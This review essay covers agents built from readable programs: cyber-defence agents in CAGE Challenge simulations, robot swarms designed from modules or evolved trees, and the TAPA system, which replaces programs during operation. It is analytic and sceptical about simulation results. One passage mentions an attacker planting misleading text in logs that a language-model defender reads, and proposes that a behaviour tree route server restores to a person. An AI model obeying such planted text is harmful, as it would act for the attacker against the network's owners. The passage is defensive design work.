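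The monitor also depends on what the defender can observe. An undetected intrusion may leave all 52 bits unchanged, so the monitor may have nothing unusual to flag. A harmless software update could produce observations that don't appear in the records. If the agent responded to that false alarm by restoring machines, it would interrupt people's work for no reason.

### Inferring the attacker's actions

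The defender in CAGE Challenge 2 sees some effects of an attack but not the attacker's moves. The Vanderbilt group's *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, June 2026) trains a set of neural networks to infer these moves from two successive observations and the defender's action between them.

One network compresses the change between the observations into a short list of numbers, and another reconstructs the later observation from that list. Because the defender's action is also an input, the list should mainly capture what the attacker did. A third network learns to imitate these lists, and a fourth translates them into a named action and its target, such as an attempt by the attacker to gain full control of enterprise server 1.

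| Attacker | Correct to the machine | Correct to the subnet |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95.28% | 99.82% |
| Exploratory | 77.71% | 97.49% |
| Changes from exploratory to direct | 83.83% | 95.85% |

The networks had no extra training for the attacker that changes strategy. Each output concerns a move the attacker has already made, although Samaddar and colleagues call the outputs predictions. This is still useful for a log or an investigation. An error rate of 22% against the exploratory attacker is high for an automatic response, since the defender could restore the wrong machine and leave the compromised one alone.

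Samaddar and colleagues used the inferred moves to look for weak points. Over 10,000 steps against each attacker, the direct attacker had full control of at least one machine in 903 steps, and the exploratory attacker in 82. The inferred moves in those steps were concentrated on a few machines, which suggests where to strengthen the defence. The researchers have not yet used this information to improve the agent. They also took the correct names of the attacker's moves from the simulator during training. A real organisation would instead need records of attacks in which someone had already identified the attacker's move at each step.

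### Attackers that learn

All these experiments used scripted attackers or combinations of them. In October, the same group published a much harder test in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026). They trained neural attackers to beat two strong defenders and gave some attackers two new capabilities. One disrupts services and can distract the defender, and the other lowers the chance of detecting a break-in from 95% to 10%.

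The defenders were CardiffUni's agent and KEEP, which uses a neural network suited to computer networks of different shapes. The table gives KEEP's total reward per episode, averaged over 1,000 episodes against each attacker. Before retraining, KEEP scored −14.9 against the direct attacker and −16.8 against the exploratory one.

| New capabilities | Learned attacker, before retraining | Learned attacker, after retraining | Direct attacker, after retraining | Exploratory attacker, after retraining |
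|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Disruption | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealth | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

With both capabilities, the learned attacker disrupted the operational server, the most important machine to protect, in 63% of all steps, even though the defender had an excellent score against the scripted attackers.

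CardiffUni's agent, which won the challenge, failed even against an attacker with no new capabilities. The two scripted attackers never disrupted the operational server it was defending, but an attacker trained with the same set of actions did so in 66% of steps. The agent had therefore learned a defence that was specific to the two scripted attackers.

Retraining KEEP against a mixture of learned and scripted attackers recovered most of the lost performance, but lowered its score against the scripted attackers by a few points. However, the final test used the attacker that KEEP had just trained against, and Potteiger and colleagues did not train a new one to beat the retrained defender. They left CardiffUni's agent out of the retraining because its rule for choosing between its two networks did not fit their method.

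Both defenders were neural networks and neither contained a behaviour tree, so these were not failures of programmatic defenders. A neural network also chose the attacker's actions. The only tree in the experiment shaped the attacker's reward. Experts divided an attack into stages and arranged them in a tree, and the attacker earned points for progress from one stage to the next.

The tree made the attackers far more effective. With both new capabilities, attackers trained on the challenge's own reward disrupted the server in 24% of steps against CardiffUni's agent and 15% against KEEP, while attackers trained with the tree disrupted it in 67% and 63%. This is good evidence that a symbolic structure can carry expert knowledge into a learning system, although the designers had to write the tree by hand. Defenders can use the resulting attackers to find weaknesses before someone else does.

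It is unknown whether the 2024 defensive tree would do better against such attackers. It probably shares some of the weakness, because its controllers had the same design as CardiffUni's and were trained against the same two scripts. The tree can switch between these controllers, but switching doesn't help if a new attacker can beat both.

### How far simulation results carry

Scripted attackers are one of several shortcuts that can make a simulated defender look better than it is. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and checks them for 11 common methodological faults. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. About 67% did not adequately examine how much results varied between training runs, 61% did not fully account for the defender's limited view, and 41% used environments that were at least partly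 oversimplified.

McFadden and colleagues also showed how sensitive results can be to a small design choice. In a fast replica of CAGE Challenge 2, they changed only which side moved first at each step:

| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 |

A defender that had always moved first lost 55 more points when the attacker moved first. The behaviour tree beat CardiffUni's agent by about 12 points. The two experiments used different defenders and software, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but turn order, an arbitrary rule of the simulator, may matter more than the design of the agent. Real networks don't have turns. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to avoid turns where possible and otherwise to test how much they affect the results.

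Defenders trained against one scripted attacker were similarly fragile. In the same replica, a defender trained against the direct attacker scored −19.0 against that attacker and −104.1 against the exploratory one. Training against both attackers helped little. On an even mixture of the two, the resulting defender scored −60.2, while the defender trained only against the direct attacker scored −61.4.

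The 39% gain should be read with these findings in mind. Potteiger and colleagues tested their agents over 1,000 episodes, which averages out luck during play but not during training, and they appear to have trained only one controller for each attacker. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs and preferably 20 or more. They also recommend giving competing methods the same information and abilities, a condition that the comparison with CardiffUni's agent did not meet.

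In another of their experiments, on evading malware detection, agents that picked actions at random achieved a large part of the performance of trained agents. This result is particularly relevant to libraries of symbolic actions. Researchers should check how well random choice does with the same library before they credit a clever meta-policy.

Hicks and colleagues attribute the difference between a simulator and a real network partly to the simulated machines, users and attackers, and partly to how designers turn a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Symbolic actions mainly affect the second of these. A program called Restore may correspond closely to what an operator does even if the simulated server it acts on behaves nothing like a real one.

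Without realistic simulated users, a defender may learn to stop attacks by blocking normal traffic, and the total reward will not show this if it leaves out the blocked traffic. Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting, alongside the total reward, what happened on the network, such as which machines the attacker reached and where the defender intervened. Readable action names make these reports easier to compile.

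The software behind CAGE Challenge 2 has faults. Hicks and colleagues describe a later version that corrects several of them. They also describe another group that tried to extend the simulator but gave up and built a new one. That group's complaints included a network layout that was hard to change, weak attackers and the lack of a version that runs on real software.

Some agents have been transferred from simulators to real systems. A British defence research programme, for example, trained an agent in a simulator called PrimAITE and moved it to PalisAIDE, an environment of virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues report that the programme had some success, but only after considerable engineering. The published results on Evolving Behavior Trees all come from simulation. They support the idea that a defender should be able to change its strategy during an attack, but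 they can't be used to predict how often such a defender would protect a real server.

### Language models as defenders

A language model can choose from the same named actions without any training on the network. Castro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, using CAGE Challenge 4, a later task in which several agents defend a network together. They formed teams of language models and reinforcement-learning agents and let them exchange messages. One motivation was that language models can give a reason for each action, while reinforcement-learning agents take a lot of resources to train and are often hard to explain or to move to another network. The results cannot be compared with the behaviour tree's scores in CAGE Challenge 2 because the two tasks are too different.

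A behaviour tree records which branch the agent followed, but it does not explain the choices made by the neural components inside the tree. A language model can generate a paragraph of reasons for restoring a server, although those reasons may not be what caused the choice.

Small neural controllers choose actions much faster than language models that reason before acting. Lohn and colleagues measured the winning agents from CAGE Challenge 2 at about one millisecond per action, while a language model that reasons first usually needs seconds or longer. The difference matters little if the next step is a scan that takes ten minutes, but it could matter a great deal against an attack that destroys data as soon as it begins.

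Hicks and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has an advantage over pre-trained models because it learns only from the environment, not from what people already believe. Attackers often exploit assumptions that a system's designers made. The results from October weaken this argument, since the neural defenders had learned their own assumptions from two scripted opponents. A language model has at least been trained on text about a wider range of attacks, although its general knowledge may be wrong for a particular network.

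Designers can combine the two approaches. A language model could investigate an alert and propose an action, while a behaviour tree checks the preconditions and sends any request to restore the operational server to a person. The tree would enforce that rule even if the model misread the logs or an attacker planted misleading text in them.

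## Programmatic control of robot swarms

Each robot in a swarm usually runs its own copy of a program, whereas in CAGE Challenge 2 a single agent makes every decision for the defence. The program reads only what that robot can sense nearby, but the goal concerns the whole group. Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, note that there is no generally applicable method for working out what each robot should do to produce a desired group behaviour. Designers typically write a program, watch the swarm in simulation, change the program and try again.

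### Flocking rules

The classic example is flocking. In 1987, Craig Reynolds published a model in which each simulated bird follows three rules: keep away from neighbours that are too close (separation), stay near the group (cohesion) and match the neighbours' velocity (alignment). Robots usually need a fourth rule, goal-seeking. Each rule produces a vector, and a weighted sum of the four gives the robot's acceleration:

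$$\mathbf{a}=w_s\mathbf{S}+w_c\mathbf{C}+w_a\mathbf{A}+w_g\mathbf{G}$$

In one simple version of the rules, each neighbour at distance *d* metres adds a push of 1/*d* to the separation vector. Cohesion points from the robot to the average position of its neighbours, alignment is their average velocity minus the robot's own, and goal-seeking is a vector of length 1 towards the goal.

Suppose a robot at (0, 0) is moving east at 1 metre per second towards a distant goal, so its velocity is (1, 0). Neighbour A is 1 metre ahead with velocity (1, 1), and neighbour B is 2 metres to the north with velocity (1, 0).

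| Rule | Calculation | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | (−1, 0) from A plus (0, −0.5) from B | (−1, −0.5) |
| Cohesion | Midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 2) | (0.5, 1) |
| Alignment | (1, 0.5) minus (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Goal-seeking | Due east | (1, 0) |

If all weights are 1, the acceleration is (0.5, 1). After half a second the robot's velocity is (1.25, 0.5), so it has sped up and turned about 22° towards the north. If the separation weight is 3, the acceleration is (−1.5, 0) and the new velocity is (0.25, 0). The robot keeps its heading but slows to a quarter of its original speed, which lets A pull away.

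The effect of a weight on the group is harder to see. Suppose two robots travel at the same velocity towards a distant goal. Alignment is zero and goal-seeking pulls both equally, so only separation and cohesion affect their spacing. These balance when *w<sub>s</sub>*/*d* = *w<sub>c</sub>d*, which gives a spacing of √(*w<sub>s</sub>*/*w<sub>c</sub>*). That is 1 metre with equal weights and 1.73 metres with a separation weight of 3. For three robots in an equilateral triangle, the spacing is √(2*w<sub>s</sub>*/*w<sub>c</sub>*), or 1.41 metres with equal weights. The spacing therefore depends on the number of robots, which is not in the program. For large flocks that must also avoid obstacles, designers generally have to run simulations to find the effect of a weight.

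### Assembling programs from modules

AutoMoDe, short for automatic modular design, is a family of methods that automate this trial and error:

1. Experts write a library of simple behaviours, such as moving towards a light, and conditions, such as detecting a black floor. They do this once for many missions.
2. For each mission, someone supplies a formula that scores the whole group.
3. An optimiser assembles modules into a state machine, gives every simulated robot a copy and scores the group. It tries many machines and keeps the best.
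4. The real robots run that machine without changes.

Some versions assemble behaviour trees instead, but in many settings these have performed no better than state machines.

Garzón Ramos and Birattari's version, Pistacchio, programs five "shepherd" robots to control ten "sheep", which run fixed programs. All are simulated e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots with coloured lights. Pistacchio has ten modules:

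| Behaviours | Conditions for changing behaviour |
|---|---|
| Exploration: walk at random | The floor is black |
| Stop: stand still | The floor is grey |
| Colour-following: approach robots that show a chosen colour | The floor is white |
| Colour-elusion: move away from robots that show a chosen colour | The robot sees a chosen colour |
| Circling: move in a circle | None, only a fixed probability |

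Each behaviour also sets the robot's lights to cyan, magenta, yellow or off. A machine can have at most four states, with at most four transitions out of each. The following invented machine could herd sheep that follow magenta lights onto white parts of the floor:

```
State 1: Exploration, lights magenta
         If the floor is white: go to State 2 (probability 0.9)
State 2: Stop, lights magenta
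         Go to State 1 (probability 0.01 at each step)
```

The shepherd wanders, and nearby sheep follow it. When it stops on a white area, they gather around it, and any sheep that touches the white floor stays there. The shepherd waits for an average of 100 steps of a tenth of a second each, or ten seconds, before it looks for more sheep.

Even with these limits, the optimiser has a huge number of machines to choose from. Each transition can use any of five conditions and lead to any of three other states. With four states and four transitions from each, that allows about 4 × 10²¹ machines before any tuning of colours or probabilities, counting different orderings of the same transitions separately. The optimiser, Iterated F-race, can run up to 100,000 simulations. It tests a batch of machines, drops those that do clearly worse, and draws the next batch from machines similar to those that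 remain.

Garzón Ramos and Birattari tested three missions (gathering the sheep, scattering them and herding them to marked areas) with three types of sheep. Neither the optimiser nor the three human designers had access to the sheep's programs. Pistacchio's machines outperformed those the humans built from the same modules, and so did neural networks evolved for the same missions. All the tests were in simulation, where modular and neural methods often perform about equally well.

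### From simulation to real robots

The two approaches differ more in the reality gap, the performance lost when a controller designed in simulation runs on real robots. *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared Vanilla, an early version of AutoMoDe, with EvoStick, which evolves the weights of a neural network. Vanilla had six behaviours, six conditions and the same four-state limit as Pistacchio. Researchers who had not helped develop either method proposed five tasks. Each method ran 200,000 simulations per task, and a swarm of 20 e-pucks then ran each resulting controller ten times.

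| Task | Result on real robots |
|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with one open side | Vanilla significantly better |
| Cover as much area as possible while staying connected | EvoStick better |
| Spread out but avoid black areas | Similar, within a few centimetres |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | Vanilla significantly better |
| Gather on a black area | Vanilla significantly better |

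Vanilla also ranked significantly higher across all five tasks combined, but in the connected-coverage task the reality gap affected it more than it affected EvoStick.

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues later ran a larger comparison, published as *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (*Nature Communications*, 2021). They tested nine neural methods against Chocolate, a successor to Vanilla with the same types of module. The five missions included foraging and passing through a gate in the right direction. Each method produced ten controllers per mission, again for 20 e-pucks and with 200,000 simulations each.

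| Method | In simulation | On real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Nine neural methods | Similar to Chocolate, sometimes better | Large drop, to only marginally better than a random walk |
| Chocolate | Good | Smaller drop, significantly better than every neural method |
| Random walk | Worse than all the others | Almost unchanged |

Hasselmann and colleagues explain this as overfitting. An optimiser selects whatever behaviour works in the simulator, even if it depends on the simulator's errors. In this simulator, for example, robots slid along walls and past each other more easily than real robots do. A neural network that sets the wheel speeds ten times a second can exploit such an error in more ways than a machine built from fixed modules can. The random walk, which no optimiser had tuned, supports this explanation. It performed almost the same in simulation and in reality, so the simulator was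 reasonably accurate.

If the explanation is right, restricting people to modules should help them too. Francesca and colleagues tested this with five swarm-robotics experts, who had four hours for each task and could not try their programs on real robots. Each expert solved one task with any code they liked and another with Vanilla's modules. The unrestricted programs did well in simulation but poorly in reality, where they ranked significantly below Vanilla. The programs made from modules ranked first among all the methods. Every expert used the modules on the second day, so practice may have helped, but they could learn little from a simulator about how it differs from reality.

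A network with few weights can still overfit, so restriction must mean more than having fewer parameters to tune. EvoStick's network in the 2021 study had 25 inputs, two outputs and no hidden layer, and therefore 50 weights. Other networks in the study had a hidden layer and about 350 weights. Both kinds performed poorly on real robots.

The content of the modules may matter as much as their number. In the 2021 study, real robots controlled by neural networks tended to get stuck in clusters, mostly against walls. Every Vanilla behaviour except Stop includes an obstacle-avoidance routine that an expert wrote in advance, and part of the modular methods' advantage may come from this routine. Researchers could test this by giving the neural networks the same routine and repeating the comparison.

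Later evidence is mixed. *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023) compared EvoStick with Chocolate and a variant of Chocolate that learns its goal from demonstrations, using 20 real robots and four missions. All three methods performed worse on the real robots than in simulation. The two modular methods beat EvoStick in one mission and performed about the same in the other three. EvoStick and Chocolate had only 10,000 simulations each, a twentieth of the number used in the earlier work, which may have given EvoStick's neural networks less opportunity to overfit. Hasselmann and colleagues mention stopping the optimisation early as a possible remedy.

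These comparisons leave out the work of creating the modules. Hasselmann points out in a thesis that this work requires expertise in swarm robotics, which makes modular methods harder to set up than neural ones.

### What people learned from evolved trees

Evolutionary algorithms can produce both neural networks and behaviour trees. In *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018) evolved trees for 25 Kilobots, small robots that move by vibrating. The robots had to carry imaginary food from an outer area to a central nest. A score of 1 would mean that every robot shuttled straight back and forth, for a total of about 300 deliveries in five minutes. The best tree scored 0.075 in simulation and 0.058 on the real robots, or roughly 22 and 17 deliveries.

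Jones and colleagues removed redundant code by hand and found three branches:

```
Selector
  1. If outside the food area, move forward
  2. Turn left and move forward, as long as the food gets no closer
  3. Turn left
```

Reading the tree also showed that it never used the robots' ability to signal to each other. A check in the third branch could succeed only if a robot moved 59 millimetres in half a second. A Kilobot covers about 4 millimetres in that time, so the check always fails and the second left turn after it never runs. An engineer could safely delete both, but deleting only the check would make the robot turn twice.

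*Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (Jones, Winfield and colleagues, 2019) describes a second experiment, in which nine robots evolved their own trees for pushing a frisbee towards one end of an arena. Each robot simulated the whole swarm to evolve new trees, exchanged good trees with the others, and loaded its best one every two minutes. People could read the trees, but the reality gap was still large. At the end of 20 runs of 16 minutes, the average score was 0.21 in simulation and 0.085 in reality, equivalent to frisbee speeds of about 2.7 and 1.1 centimetres per second in the right direction. In four runs, the real frisbee moved the wrong way on average during the last two minutes.

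Jones and colleagues examined one successful tree in detail. Software cut it from 134 nodes to 9 without changing its behaviour. If the frisbee is not straight ahead, the robot circles anticlockwise until it sees the frisbee and then turns towards it. If the frisbee is straight ahead, the robot drives forward when it faces the right end of the arena, but tends to turn away as it goes.

Simulations then showed that a single robot often pushed the frisbee in a circle, while two robots pushed it steadily because their movements corrected each other. Performance grew faster than the number of robots, up to a swarm size of seven. Jones and colleagues used what they had learned to adjust four numbers in the tree. In simulation, this raised a single robot's score from 0.039 to 0.12 and the whole swarm's score from 0.27 to 0.30.

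Reading a tree can also help people adapt it to real hardware. In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014) evolved a tree for a single 20-gram flying robot to find and fly through a window. The tree succeeded in 88% of simulated flights. After a person adjusted it for the real robot, it succeeded in 54% of real flights, compared with 46% for a controller designed and tuned by hand. These figures do not show how much the adjustment helped.

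### Language models that program swarms

AutoMoDe and evolution both need a formula that scores the group, and writing one takes skill. GenSwarm lets the user describe the task in ordinary language instead. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GenSwarm*, built it from several language-model agents that work in stages:

1. One agent turns the instruction into a list of constraints, such as a minimum distance between robots.
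2. Another names the skills that the task needs. Local skills run on each robot, and global skills run on a central computer.
3. Further agents map which skills depend on others, write the code from the simplest skill upwards, and check each skill against its constraints.
4. The code runs in simulation. A model that can interpret video judges the result, and the agents revise the code. The user can also ask for changes.
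5. The system sends the code to all the real robots.

In one demonstration, the user asked the robots to surround a moving "prey" robot at a distance of 1 metre. GenSwarm produced six constraints and six skills, five of them local. The global skill gives each robot *i* an angle θ<sub>i</sub> around the prey. If the prey is at **p** and the circle has radius *r*, the robot's target is:

$$\mathbf{x}_i=\mathbf{p}+r(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i)$$

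With six robots, the angles would be 60° apart. The group's behaviour is easy to understand because each robot only has to reach its own point without hitting anything. But the central computer has already solved the hardest part of the coordination problem by assigning the angles. If a robot broke down, the circle would have a gap until something assigned new angles.

Real ground robots carried out the encirclement. Writing the code took about six minutes, and installing it took two. Revising it after human feedback, such as a request for a smaller circle, took another two. The robots had no cameras. A motion-capture system tracked them, and a server sent each robot data only about its surroundings, so the demonstration did not test whether the robots could detect each other.

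The success rates come from simulation. GenSwarm succeeded in 81% of 1,000 trials on ten tasks, including flocking, exploration and pursuit. In a comparison on six tasks, it succeeded in 74% of trials, while Code as Policies succeeded in 40% and MetaGPT, a system for writing general software, in 31%. Ji and colleagues excluded Code as Policies and MetaGPT programs that could not run, which raised those two systems' scores. The video check contributed little, since GenSwarm reached 71% without it. The language models were o1-mini and GPT-4o, both long outdated, so current models would probably do better.

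GenSwarm writes its code before the mission, whereas in Hu and colleagues' formation experiment, a language model adapts the controls of simulated aircraft during flight.

Language models can also supply individual tactics for a larger system. Douglas, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Building Large-Scale Drone Defenses from Small-Team Strategies*, combined hand-written and machine-written rules for drones that protect a target. A genetic algorithm first finds good teams of up to eight defenders against up to five attackers. A second algorithm divides a large attack into small groups and assigns a team to each. It estimates the chance of stopping all of them as:

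$$V=\prod_i P(r_i,b_i)$$

Here *P*(*r<sub>i</sub>*, *b<sub>i</sub>*) is the measured success rate of *b<sub>i</sub>* defenders against *r<sub>i</sub>* attackers. If three teams each succeed 90% of the time, the estimate is 0.9³, or about 73%. The formula assumes the teams do not affect each other, so Douglas and colleagues also simulate the full battle and use the results to improve the choice of teams. The method handled up to 45 defenders and 30 attackers. The simulation was two-dimensional, every drone could see all the others, and the attackers flew along wavy paths instead of reacting to the defence.

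### From one robot's program to the group's behaviour

The main objection to calling these swarms interpretable is that someone can fully understand a robot's program without knowing what the group will do. Alan Winfield, one of the researchers behind the frisbee experiment, said in a University of Bristol announcement that the system's decision-making was "understandable by humans", which is a fair description of one robot's choice between two behaviours. But the nine-node tree contains nothing about cooperation, and the researchers needed simulations to see how two robots steadied the frisbee. Jones and colleagues accept in their 2018 paper that understanding an evolved tree does not make the swarm's behaviour predictable.

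In the study by Francesca and colleagues, the experts presumably understood the unrestricted programs they had written, yet they could not foresee how badly those programs would work on 20 real robots.

Jones and colleagues reply that understanding the individual program makes it easier to gain insight into the group. The frisbee experiment supports this more modest claim. Knowing the two behaviours helped the researchers explain what they saw in the simulations and choose which numbers to change. This would have been harder with a neural network.

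Another reply is to specify and check the group's behaviour directly. Francesca and colleagues count two robots as connected if they are less than 0.25 metres apart. A safety engineer could use this definition to require:

$$\Box\,(\text{all robots belong to one connected group})$$

People can understand this requirement without reading any robot's program. It is stricter than the score in the connected-coverage task. That score depends only on the robots' final positions, so a swarm could split up halfway through a mission, come back together and still get the full score.

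Proving such a requirement is difficult because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can be in any of 100 places and four program states, it has 400 possible states, and 20 robots together have 400²⁰, or about 10⁵². Model checkers cannot list every state, but they can handle some systems of this size by exploiting their structure. Engineers can instead estimate the risk from simulations. If 300 independent runs contain no violation, engineers can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 1%. This estimate applies only to the simulated conditions, so it can still be wrong for real robots because of the reality gap.

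A designer can also make the group easier to understand by giving it a temporary hierarchy. One robot leads for part of a mission, collecting reports from the others and assigning their roles, then gives up control. An operator can then read the group's plan in one place, much like the list of angles in GenSwarm. However, the swarm depends on its leader and on the radio links to it. If the leader fails, the others need a rule for choosing a replacement, and that rule must work even when some robots cannot communicate with each other. Otherwise, two parts of the swarm might choose different leaders and carry out conflicting plans.

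## Replacing programs while the agent is running

A program that worked when engineers wrote it can fail when the agent's environment changes. A rate limit chosen for last year's traffic may slow down customers now, and flocking weights tuned in calm air may not hold a formation in a storm. If the agent's policy is a neural network, retraining it can take hours or days, while a flood of traffic can take a server offline in seconds. Another option is to keep the policy and replace only the program that has stopped working.

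Industry rarely replaces a program while the machine is running. Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, reviewed 31 studies of behaviour trees, surveyed 46 researchers and practitioners, and held six interviews. Depending on the kind of change, only 4% to 15% of respondents thought an ordinary behaviour tree could handle it alone. But safety certification discourages changes to an industrial robot in operation, so engineers often stop the robot, change its software and restart it. Stopping is harder for an aircraft in flight or a network under attack.

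### How TAPA replaces a program

Hu and colleagues call their system TAPA, short for "training-free adaptation of programmatic agents". Hu and colleagues published it in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026. It works as follows:

1. Experts choose the logical primitives, such as Observe, Defend, Validate and Alert.
2. The designers train or configure a meta-policy, which chooses a primitive in each state. They do this once, in a simple environment.
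3. A language model writes a pool of programs for each primitive, using expert knowledge and simulations of different conditions.
4. Software monitors the agent in service. In the network test, it calls the language model if the server responds less than 50% of the time or if the number of active traffic flows exceeds three times the normal level.
5. The language model searches the records of earlier replacements. If it finds a similar case, it combines programs from the pool. Otherwise it writes a new one.
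6. The candidates run in a shadow simulation, which tests them alongside the live system without affecting it.
7. A candidate that performs well enough replaces the old program behind the primitive.
8. The system stores a record of the change for later use.

Step 5 looks for the best mapping *M* from primitives to programs after the environment has changed from version *v* to version *v* + 1:

$$M^{*}=\arg\max_{M}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{v+1}\mid \pi^{*},E_{v+1},M(\mathcal{L})\right]$$

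Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of primitives, *E* is the environment and *R* is the reward. The meta-policy π\* stays fixed. Hu and colleagues build the program for each primitive *L<sub>i</sub>* from existing programs *P<sub>j</sub>*:

$$M(L_i)=\bigcup_{j}\left(P_j\odot \mathrm{op}_j\right)$$

The operation op<sub>j</sub> can be "and", "or", addition, deletion or modification. In the paper's example, the server responds only 22% of the time. One program in the pool limits each sender's rate, and another combines a rate limit with a blacklist. The language model joins the two with "and". In the shadow simulation, the combined program raises uptime to 72%, so it goes into service. The formula does not specify which rate limit applies if the two programs set different ones.

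The search keeps the meta-policy fixed, so it finds the best programs for that meta-policy, but a different meta-policy with different programs might do better. Hu and colleagues partly allow for this by letting TAPA also prepare alternative meta-policies as backups when conditions change a lot, but they report no results for these.

They print one record of a replacement, which contains the following:

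| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Conditions | 1,000 to 10,000 packets per second, delays of 50 to 600 milliseconds, up to 45% of packets lost |
| Old program | P4.0 |
| New program | P4.0, P4.1 and P4.2 together |
| New settings | Rate limit of 500, blacklist threshold of 0.8 |
| Shadow simulation | Success rate of 95%, response time of 2.3 seconds |
| Reason | The traffic pattern matches a larger attack |
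| Rollback available | Yes |

An engineer investigating a complaint could use this record to find out what changed and why. The record omits the number of trials behind the 95% figure and how many legitimate customers the new program blocked in those trials.

### The denial-of-service test

Hu and colleagues tested TAPA in simulated networks with a capacity of 100 megabits per second. They trained or configured every defender in a network with 10 servers, 10 bots and 30 customers, where the bots opened connections until the servers had none left. Four further tests changed the type of attack, the number of machines, or both. In the largest network, 40 bots each sent 50 megabits per second, for a total of 20 times the network's capacity.

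The table gives the overall uptime across the tests. Its last two columns convert the percentages for the largest network into machines.

| Defender | Uptime | Bots identified, of 40 | Customers wrongly flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules | 48.1% | 6 | 12 |
| Q-learning, fixed programs | 55.7% | 37 | 70 |
| Neural network, fixed programs | 70.5% | 39 | 45 |
| Language model acting directly | 27.6% | 18 | 37 |
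| TAPA | 77.7% | 40 | 10 |

TAPA's false-positive rate of 12.5% in the largest network means it wrongly flagged 10 of 80 legitimate customers. It flagged no legitimate customers in the other four networks.

The neural network with fixed programs is the most informative comparison, because TAPA's meta-policy uses the same type of network. Replacing programs raised uptime by 7.2 percentage points. In a network with 80 customers and only 10 bots, the fixed system wrongly flagged 51 customers and TAPA none. But TAPA also did slightly better in the training network, where the fixed system wrongly flagged 2 of 30 customers, so some of the difference may not come from adapting to new conditions.

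The comparison favours TAPA because the other defenders could not change after the first network, while TAPA's language model could draw on expert knowledge such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. Hu and colleagues report no uptime for a network retrained on the new attacks, so the experiment does not show how much performance, if any, TAPA loses by avoiding retraining. They also do not say whether the simulations used to build the program pool included the test networks.

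The defender that chose actions directly used GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrote TAPA's programs. Comparing their results therefore gives weak evidence about whether a language model is better at choosing actions or writing programs. Both models are now old, and a current model might do much better in either role.

Each simulated scenario also lasted only 5 seconds, so a gain of 7.2 points amounts to about a third of a second of extra service per scenario. The paper's appendix gives the period for detecting poor performance as 20 seconds, longer than a whole scenario, so it is unclear whether TAPA replaced programs during an attack or between repeated runs. Hu and colleagues also don't report whether the simulation paused while the language model was writing. A real attack would continue during that time.

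Every detection and false-positive percentage corresponds to a whole number of machines, so each figure probably comes from a single run. Another run could have given a different result.

### The formation test

In the second test, ten simulated aircraft had to fly in a circle with a radius of 500 units. They followed flocking rules. TAPA had two primitives: Formation Control, which sets the rules' weights and distances, and Defend, which can filter out suspicious messages. If the aircraft failed to hold the formation within 150 simulation frames, GPT-4o proposed new settings or programs.

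When malicious aircraft sent false information to their neighbours, the formation without TAPA, which used fixed settings, shrank to a radius of 359.8, an error of 28%. With TAPA, the radius was 494.3, an error of 1.1%. Hu and colleagues do not compare TAPA with a conventional controller that adjusts its own weights, which might also have recovered.

The score for formation quality is the average of two parts, each with a minimum of zero:

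$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0,\,100-\beta E_{\text{radius}})+\max(0,\,100-\gamma\sigma_{\text{height}})\right]$$

*E*<sub>radius</sub> is the error in the radius, σ<sub>height</sub> measures how much the aircraft differ in altitude, and β and γ set the penalties. The score does not measure the spacing around the circle, so five aircraft bunched at each end of a diameter could get the maximum score even though they might be about to collide.

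Hu and colleagues used this score to test which parts of TAPA matter in a storm. They removed the expert knowledge, the records of past replacements, or both, and let the language model adapt the formation three times:

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAPA | 72.3 | 81.7 | 86.2 |
| Without past records | 65.1 | 68.9 | 62.4 |
| Without expert knowledge | 38.6 | 54.2 | 62.7 |
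| Without both | 4.2 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

Expert knowledge mattered most at the start. Without it, the first attempt scored 38.6 instead of 72.3, although the score then rose in each round. Without past records, the system started well but did not keep improving. GPT-4o on its own achieved almost nothing, so the "training-free" system still needed preparation. Experts had to supply their knowledge, and earlier simulations probably supplied the records that helped in the first round. A current coding agent that can run its own tests would probably need less help.

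Two of the incomplete versions scored lower in the third round than in the second, and Hu and colleagues do not explain why. TAPA is supposed to test every candidate in a shadow simulation, so either the test did not detect the problem or the conditions changed afterward.

### What a shadow simulation can show

Hu and colleagues' claim that the design "guarantees safety and performance before deployment" is stronger than their experiments support. The researchers did not prove any safety property of any program, or test whether people could read the programs the language model produced.

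A shadow simulation is a test, and tests cover only some of a system's possible behaviours, while model checking covers every execution that the model allows (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*). Establishing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1% would take 300 trials without a failure. At 5 seconds each, these would take 25 minutes, unless the simulator ran faster than real time or ran many trials at once.

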